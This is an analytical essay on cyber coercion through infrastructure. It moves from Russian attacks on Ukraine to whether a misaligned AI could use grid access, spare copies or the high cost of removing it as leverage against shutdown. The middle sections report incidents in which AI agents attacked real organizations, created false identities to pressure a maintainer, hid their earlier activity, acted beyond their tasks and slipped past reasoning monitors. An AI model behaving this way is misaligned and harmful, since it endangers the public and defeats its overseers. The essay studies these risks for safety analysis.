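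An attacker who works fast has less time to learn how a system behaves and is more likely to make mistakes. Entering more networks gives more people a chance to notice. If each victim independently has a 2 per cent chance of spotting the intruder, an attacker who enters 100 networks has about a 13 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and one who enters 500 has practically none. Limiting the damage to chosen targets takes extra time and usually makes the attack smaller.

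Maschmeyer tested the theory on five attacks on Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, four of them attributed to Sandworm, a group in Russian military intelligence. Sandworm spent 19 months preparing the 2015 blackout and 31 months, counted from the same start, preparing the one in Kyiv. Both could have been severe, but the attackers lost control of the outcome each time when the operators switched to manual operation.

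In June 2017, after six months of preparation, Sandworm released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and destroyed data. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reduced the country's output that year by about 0.5 per cent. It also spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. The United States later imposed sanctions and indicted six Russian officers. That October Sandworm released BadRabbit, which it had spent twice as long preparing and had kept from spreading by itself. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets.

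This is fairly good evidence, because Russia had many advantages in Ukraine, from a shared language to Russian-made equipment in the power plants. But five attacks are a small sample, and Maschmeyer's judgement that NotPetya went out of control depends on what its makers wanted. If they did not much mind hitting other countries, they got speed and intensity in exchange for a loss of control they could accept.

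NotPetya would have been useless for coercion in any case. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid. In the inequality, *q* equaled *p*, so victims had no reason to give in to any demand.

A blackout is more promising in this respect, because attackers who have broken nothing can turn the power back on, much as the captors of Hippias's children could return them. But the victim has no reliable way to check that the intruders have left the network permanently, and little reason to trust a promise to leave from someone who got in secretly.

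### Whether access gives leverage

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) asked how well coercion theory works for network attacks. They considered four requirements, which Passchier (2020) lists as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. Credibility is difficult when using a capability means losing it. Communication is difficult because hackers usually prefer to stay anonymous, and Gartzke asks, "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Reassurance is difficult when intruders are hidden.

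The Polish attacks show how confusing this can be for the victim. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska attributed them to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group. No one had made a public demand, so even if Poland had wanted to comply, it would have had to guess what to do.

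Gartzke also stresses that the damage is temporary. Once a power cut is over, the victim has already borne the loss and has no reason to change its policy because of it. He imagines Japan attacking Pearl Harbor with bombs that disabled ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have started a war with the United States and gained almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade at once. He concludes that network attacks are useful mainly alongside ordinary force, so they mostly help countries that are already strong. The blackout during the raid on Caracas fits this conclusion well, whatever caused it.

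Gartzke's argument about temporary damage is weaker than he suggests, because victims of any punishment give in to avoid future harm, not to recover past losses. Ukraine's crews repair missile damage too, and Russia keeps attacking. A hacker who could cause a blackout every week would have a real threat even if each one lasted only six hours. The weakness of network access is that using it tends to show the victim how to prevent the next attack, so the problem is again survivability.

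Evidence from wars mostly supports the sceptics. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine, with additional data from Syria. The cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides had trouble responding to events on the battlefield. These findings are less informative about whether a long blackout would change a government's behaviour, because neither side managed to cause one.

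Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 gave its hackers a much bigger opportunity. According to a Carnegie Endowment study, their disruptive attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly but did negligible damage afterwards. Gavin Wilde thinks Russia attacked Ukraine's civilian networks to wear down people's will, the same reason air forces bomb power stations, and that the record of such bombing should have discouraged it. Russia used missiles to cut off Ukrainians' electricity that autumn.

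The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* (2018) put the success rate of coercive cyber operations at under 5 per cent, far below the roughly 35 per cent that Downes found for compellence in general. The figures are hard to compare, because researchers often have to infer what a secret attack was meant to achieve. Lonergan and Poznansky think both sides of the debate expect too much. Coercion often fails whatever the means, and leaders may try a network attack because it looks cheap and they have no better option. A victim who realizes this has another reason to hold out.

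Other writers expect much more from network attacks. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Jason Healey suggested that Russia might coerce the United States with an operation like SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, in which Russian spies gained potential access to thousands of organizations and stole data from a small share of them. If they had instead wiped every machine they could reach, Healey thought, the shock might have made Washington back down. SolarWinds seems to count against Maschmeyer's theory, since the spies combined a very large scale with months of secrecy. But they were quietly stealing information, and nobody has shown that they could have caused a specific, severe effect in all those places at once.

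Healey (2022) also objected that Maschmeyer's assessment left out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that hackers can be useful in many situations but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks argues instead that US Cyber Command is slow, taking weeks or months, because it inherited the habits of an intelligence agency, not because the technology requires it. If so, a differently organized attacker might gain speed without giving up as much intensity or control. CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine* treats attacks on infrastructure through networks and in space as a new way to put gradual pressure on a society.

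Criminals have had more success than governments at coercion through network access. Colonial Pipeline paid DarkSide about $4.4 million within about a day, though American authorities later recovered roughly half. The company was already suffering, so *p* was close to 1. The gang also had an interest in keeping its word, because future victims would not pay if past ones got nothing in return. Above all, *C* was tiny compared with the cost of a closed pipeline. Nobody has yet used a blackout to obtain anything as valuable to the victim as territory or an alliance.

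## Whether infrastructure access would let a misaligned AI hurt without winning

An AI with access to a power grid might demand that nobody switch it off, which could sound like as small a concession as the ransom Colonial Pipeline paid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have a strong incentive to avoid being switched off, since it could then achieve almost none of its goals. They suggest that it might hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage.

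The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It does not apply to an AI that doesn't act on goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building systems of this kind, which would only explain and predict and so would have nothing to bargain for.

### What winning would mean for an AI

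An AI would win a conflict with people by making them unable to shut it down, retrain it or cut off its hardware. To hurt without winning, it would have to do decisive harm, or credibly threaten to, while they could still defeat it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, using a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The definition covers AI systems that nobody controls any longer, where regaining control would be either impossible or extremely costly. If it is impossible, the AI has won. If it is only extremely costly, people could still defeat the AI, but they may decide not to try because of the cost.

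The comparison with an army is loose, because an off switch doesn't stand between an AI and a power station. A line of trenches protects the villages behind it even in a surprise attack, but an off switch protects nobody until somebody notices a problem and uses it. That makes it more like a counterforce attack, which has to destroy the enemy's weapons before he fires them.

An AI could also harm people without trying to coerce them. Rendall and colleagues think the most important danger is an AI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for example by consuming resources they need. That would be brute force in Schelling's sense, since the AI would not need people to agree to anything.

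### Getting into industrial networks

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that a model had for the first time completed an attack on its simulated industrial network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two practice networks. One imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to attack. The other, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, completed the office network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the Cooling Tower attack in 3 of 10.

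An earlier version had failed Cooling Tower that spring. AISI explained at the time that the model had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The test was also easier than a real attack. The networks were small and undefended, the model started with a foothold inside, and there were no operators to switch to manual control, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.

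*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the last stage of such an attack more closely. The researchers connected simulated industrial processes to four commercial models of programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps. Each AI got a network connection to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values in the controller mattered. Five AI models made 240 attempts in total.

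| Furthest point reached | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never read valid data from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Read data but changed nothing the process depended on | 5 | 2% |
| Changed something the process depended on, but did not sustain the harm | 62 | 26% |
| Sustained the harm | 75 | 31% |

At least one attempt succeeded on every combination of controller and process. Among attempts that changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44 to 64 per cent when the AI could see more of what the process was doing. But a real plant has many controllers, separate safety equipment and people who may notice that something is wrong.

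Evidence on ordinary networks is broader. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic practice networks released in June, showed that leading models could exploit real flaws in websites, advance through company-like networks and alter their code to get past some defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview and estimates that the model is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting known software flaws, though the margin could be as small as 3 months or as large as 13. Epoch AI could not include Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published an average score, so the estimate rests mainly on tests with ordinary software.

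These results will soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the length would nearly triple between May and December.

AI therefore seems to partly meet the condition of reach. It can sometimes get through a network to industrial equipment and misuse it when nobody is resisting, but none of these tests shows that it could do the same to a defended national grid.

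### What the models were trying to do

The tests are also no evidence that a model would attack infrastructure unprompted, because the testers told the models to attack. Several incidents in 2026 are better evidence about intent, since the models did things nobody had asked for.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. In each case the model was doing a security exercise and had to find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

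Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. It kept stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated. To test this, Anthropic reran the model from points in the record with clearer evidence that the setting was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

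Another model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped as soon as it realized its target was real. But it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name matched the fictional target's.

Anthropic calls the two recurring problems recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate further.

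AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more troubling case from July, a hacking exercise in which the agents did have internet access. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

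So agents have now deceived people and used each other's work without being told to do either. AISI still concludes that they were trying to complete the exercise, and none tried to break out of its test environment. None of the four Anthropic incidents or the AISI case involved power or water systems, or a demand on anyone.

These models did harm, or risked it, because it helped them finish a task. That is quite different from coercion, in which Schelling's coercer holds harm in reserve and tells the victim how to avoid it. The incidents make it more plausible that an AI would enter a system without permission, but they are weak evidence that it would hold off on doing harm and use its access to bargain.

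### Many attacks at once

Sandworm's 2015 blackout took 19 months to prepare and cut power for a few hours. A group of human hackers can prepare only a few such attacks at a time. An AI could run many copies of itself, each working on a different target, so it might do much more damage even if no copy was more skilled than a good human hacker.

Suppose each attempt on a site succeeds 31 per cent of the time, as in the *PLCBench* runs. The chance of succeeding at all ten of ten sites with one attempt each is about 1 in 110,000. With five independent attempts at each site, it rises to about 19 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders, who can also warn other companies. Attacking more sites could therefore make each attack less likely to work.

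An AI might not have to break in, because power and water companies could give AI systems control of their equipment to save money. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models, their failures may no longer be isolated. An attacker who can compromise only one power company at a time faces a series of contests, which an AI that already runs fifty of them would avoid.

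Government planners have begun to consider this possibility. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants playing the president's senior national security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI controlled robots, drones and the control systems for infrastructure such as water and power. The exercise was meant to improve planning, so it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

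Defenders have AI too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could find flaws in their own software. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organizations and found that their counts of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. Some of that increase may have come from higher spending on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which had already been heavily checked, including with AI tools. Defenders who search hard enough may therefore leave attackers much less to find.

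Infrastructure may benefit from defensive AI later than other software, because plants keep equipment for decades and cannot easily stop it to install an update. Defensive AI could also share the attacker's faults. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. A company might even use copies of the misaligned model as guards, which would be a worse mistake.

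Even if an AI could attack many sites, each attack would do less harm than a nuclear weapon. Earlier blackouts suggest that most of the deaths would come over days or weeks, so the AI would have to keep the power off while engineers tried to restore it, including by hand. It could do far more harm than human hackers have done and still be far from able to destroy a society in an afternoon.

### Spare copies

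A government protects its missiles by hiding, burying or moving them. An AI model is a large computer file, so it could survive by having copies elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do now.

If people had a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each of 1,000 copies of the AI, ten would survive on average. Unlike surviving missiles, these copies could make more of themselves. If their number doubled every day, there would be over 1,000 again within a week. So people would have to find practically all the copies, or deny them the computers they need.

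A surviving copy is also much less dangerous than a surviving warhead, because it does nothing until it runs. The most capable models need expensive chips, most of which are in large data centres. People might be able to tolerate thousands of stored copies if they could watch the far fewer places with enough computing power to run one. Identical copies may also leave similar traces, so finding one could help people find the rest.

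Gruetzemacher divides the response into two stages for this reason. Responders first contain the AI by denying it the infrastructure it needs. They must then remove the threat before restoring that infrastructure, since dormant copies on other devices could otherwise start up again.

An AI that runs in only one data centre is in a weak position because the operator can cut off its network connection or power, disrupting mostly that data centre's users. It is like a government with all its warheads on one submarine. If it revealed that it had access to a power grid, people could try to shut it down before it used that access. Once shut down, it could retaliate only through something it had already set up, as the Soviet Union intended to do with Perimetr.

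An AI running in many data centres, in several countries, would be much harder to remove. Governments would have to agree that there was a threat and act at about the same time. A government might refuse if it thought the AI was helping it or suspected a trick by a rival. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination. These governments would then protect the AI for their own reasons.

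But if the AI spread out, its copies would need networks to coordinate an attack, share what they had learned or agree on a demand. If responders cut those networks, some copies might still do local damage but could not easily tell whether the others had made a deal. Any copy that promised to stop an attack would have to be able to stop all the others.

The evidence on survivability is still mostly theoretical. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone, and the AISI agents stayed in their test environments. The agents that used accounts abandoned by another agent came closest to continuing that agent's work from elsewhere, but only within a single exercise.

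### What it would cost to remove an AI

A company can remove an ordinary intruder from its network cheaply, but removing a large and widespread AI could be much more expensive. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND examines three emergency measures that the United States might try on its own against an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which the AI presents an imminent and catastrophic threat.

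The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary building materials would protect many computers, though the pulses might badly damage the power grid. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

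Another possibility is to shut down the internet. No one controls it centrally, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of it in time. Disabling some of the main connections would disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. The people fighting the AI would also lose the internet, along with many of the financial, transport and industrial systems that depend on it.

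Vermeer also considers specialized programs that would compete with the AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. These would cause less damage if they worked, but nobody knows whether they would work, and they might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. The study excludes more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to the worst case and is much less relevant to an AI that people catch early.

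The harm that removing an AI would do to people could protect it even if it made no threats. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) gives a simple model in which an AI decides whether to trade with people or steal from them, and people then decide whether to punish it. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it will trade if it expects people to punish theft. People will do so only if punishing the AI leaves them better off than tolerating the theft.

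If shutting off the internet would do 300 units of damage and the AI is doing 100, people are better off leaving the internet on. The AI can then keep doing harm until a shutdown becomes worthwhile. It would be protected in a way that no missile is, because people depend on the computers they would need to shut down.

People can reduce this protection by making shutdowns less painful. Gruetzemacher recommends securing food and medicine supplies and building spare power capacity, so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown. Knowing about these preparations might also deter the AI. If they cut the harm from a shutdown from 300 units to 80 in the example, the AI should expect people to order one.

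### An AI that needs the same power grid

An AI that blacks out a country may shut down its own computers, whereas a government that destroys a foreign city is not normally based there. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. An AI in one region might manage with fewer of them. At present, people run the factories and do most of the physical maintenance.

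This dependence makes some threats hard to believe. Large data centres usually have only a few days of fuel for their generators. An AI could try to spare the power supply to its own buildings while attacking other regions, but a widespread blackout would also stop the deliveries, repairs and chip production the AI would eventually need.

The limit on risk for two nuclear states, *G*/(*G* + *D*), helps show when dependence on the grid would restrain an AI. With a gain (*G*) of 50 and a loss (*D*) of 1,000, a coercer should accept a risk of no more than 4.8 per cent. But an AI that is about to be deleted has little left to lose by attacking. Its *D* might be only 5, and with the same gain it should accept a risk of up to 91 per cent. The AI's dependence on the grid therefore protects people least when they are about to switch it off.

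People could increase what the AI has to lose, for example by promising that if it cooperates, they will store it instead of deleting it. That would help only if the AI valued being stored and believed the promise.

A misaligned AI would stop depending on people once machines could run power stations, mine materials, make chips and repair each other without human labour. Nobody can give a reliable date for this. Thompson cites a survey published in 2024 in which AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and 50 per cent by 2047. Even if machines could do every job, somebody would still have to build enough of them. Rendall and colleagues note sceptics' point that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, though AI might speed up those stages too.

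An AI might also become independent enough for its purposes well before then. If it needed only five years to achieve its goal, existing chips and a stock of spare parts might be enough. It could also pay some people to work for it and threaten others. During the Mythos 5 incident, the model tried to buy a service from humans. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address, but it failed and found a free alternative.

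Even an AI that could withstand the consequences of doing harm might not control that harm well. In 62 of the 137 *PLCBench* attempts that changed something the process depended on, the AI did not sustain the harm it had been told to cause. Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings simulated while it affected real companies. A coercer must be able to predict what its actions will do and stop the harm when the victim gives in, but an AI with these faults might start a blackout it could not end.

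### Whether people and an AI could make a deal

Even bitter opponents usually have something to gain by avoiding a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this idea to ask whether AI systems with roughly human-level power would reach a settlement with people. Goldstein thinks the two sides could easily fail to reach one, even if neither side is irrational or cruel.

One obstacle is that the two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure. AISI found that the latest models it tested had nearly reached the limit of its standard test suite, so it could not tell how much better they were. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. An AI could demonstrate its power by attacking something, but, as with human hackers, the attack might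 show people how to stop it.

Goldstein thinks a rapid change in power would be another serious obstacle. Suppose people and an AI both want something worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting over it. If people have an 80 per cent chance of winning today, they can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and the AI can expect 20 − 10 = 10. A settlement that gives people between 70 and 90 is better for both.

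Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 60 per cent in a year. It could then expect 50 from fighting, so people could keep no more than 50. If most of what they care about lies in the future, they would do better to fight today. The AI might promise to accept less next year, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

Even a modest demand could be unacceptable if the AI will soon be much more powerful. If it asks only to stay switched on, people have to consider what it could do with the extra time. Its growing power raises *q*, the chance of suffering the harm even after giving in, so people may think they are no safer if they comply. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that people might strike first because they fear losing control, and the AI might strike first because it expects them to shut it down, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

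Goldstein also worries that people and AIs may lack obvious limits to agree on. McNamara hoped that each superpower would spare the other's cities. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare, so people would have less to offer in return. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI power, measuring that power better and even giving AI systems land or a place in democratic institutions. But an AI with its own territory and political rights might become harder to shut down.

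Thompson is more optimistic because people can make threats of their own. An AI can seize goods that already exist, but not goods people have yet to produce. If people threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient AI that wants their output should pay for it in advance. An AI that expects to rule people for a long time also has a reason to take only part of what they produce, since taking everything would leave less to take later.

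The argument works only as long as the AI needs human production. People would also have to act together, and someone who needs medicine for a sick child may accept the AI's offer while others are refusing to work. More seriously, an AI with the power to hurt could respond with a threat of its own. Xenophon's commander could not seize next year's crops either, so he threatened to burn the villages unless their people returned and submitted. An AI might similarly threaten to cut off the water until people went back to work.

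Leverage through infrastructure seems most plausible for an AI that has enough copies to survive and enough access to cause real harm, but still wants something from people. It would also have to convince them that leaving it alone would not let it win later. This may be the hardest requirement for a misaligned AI to meet, because people would already have reason to think it wanted something they would reject.

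### When bargaining might not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated stopping work on superintelligence, think an AI would not remain in such a position for long. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals its makers did not choose, and would kill everyone in pursuing them. It would not need to threaten anyone, and it would have good reason to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it.

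On this view, infrastructure access matters as a way to win or to keep people from noticing that they are losing. Schelling allowed for something similar when he wrote that a much stronger side could often skip the battle. Goldstein also sets aside the case where one side is much stronger, comparing it to people who step on an anthill without bargaining with the ants.

The argument depends on how much an AI can achieve through intelligence before it has machines of its own. Gruetzemacher thinks people may not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they build systems around physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. One example is a power control that only a person on site can operate. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a similarly hopeful RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure, and notes that such protection would also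 help against hostile states and companies. But an AI might persuade or deceive the people who operate the controls. In the AISI incident, the maintainer resisted agents using several false identities, though AISI thought that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that a superintelligence is on the way, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI's ability does not automatically give it power. Companies and governments decide how much control to give an AI, and they usually want to see it work in less important jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they put more trust in ordinary security, human control and the ability to recover from failures than in attempts to build an AI that never goes wrong.

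This is a good reason to doubt that a clever AI would soon control a country's power supply. It gives less reason to expect that people will grant access carefully. In Anthropic's incidents, a configuration mistake connected models to the internet during hacking exercises. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, switched off some of their safeguards, and later admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as the models improved.
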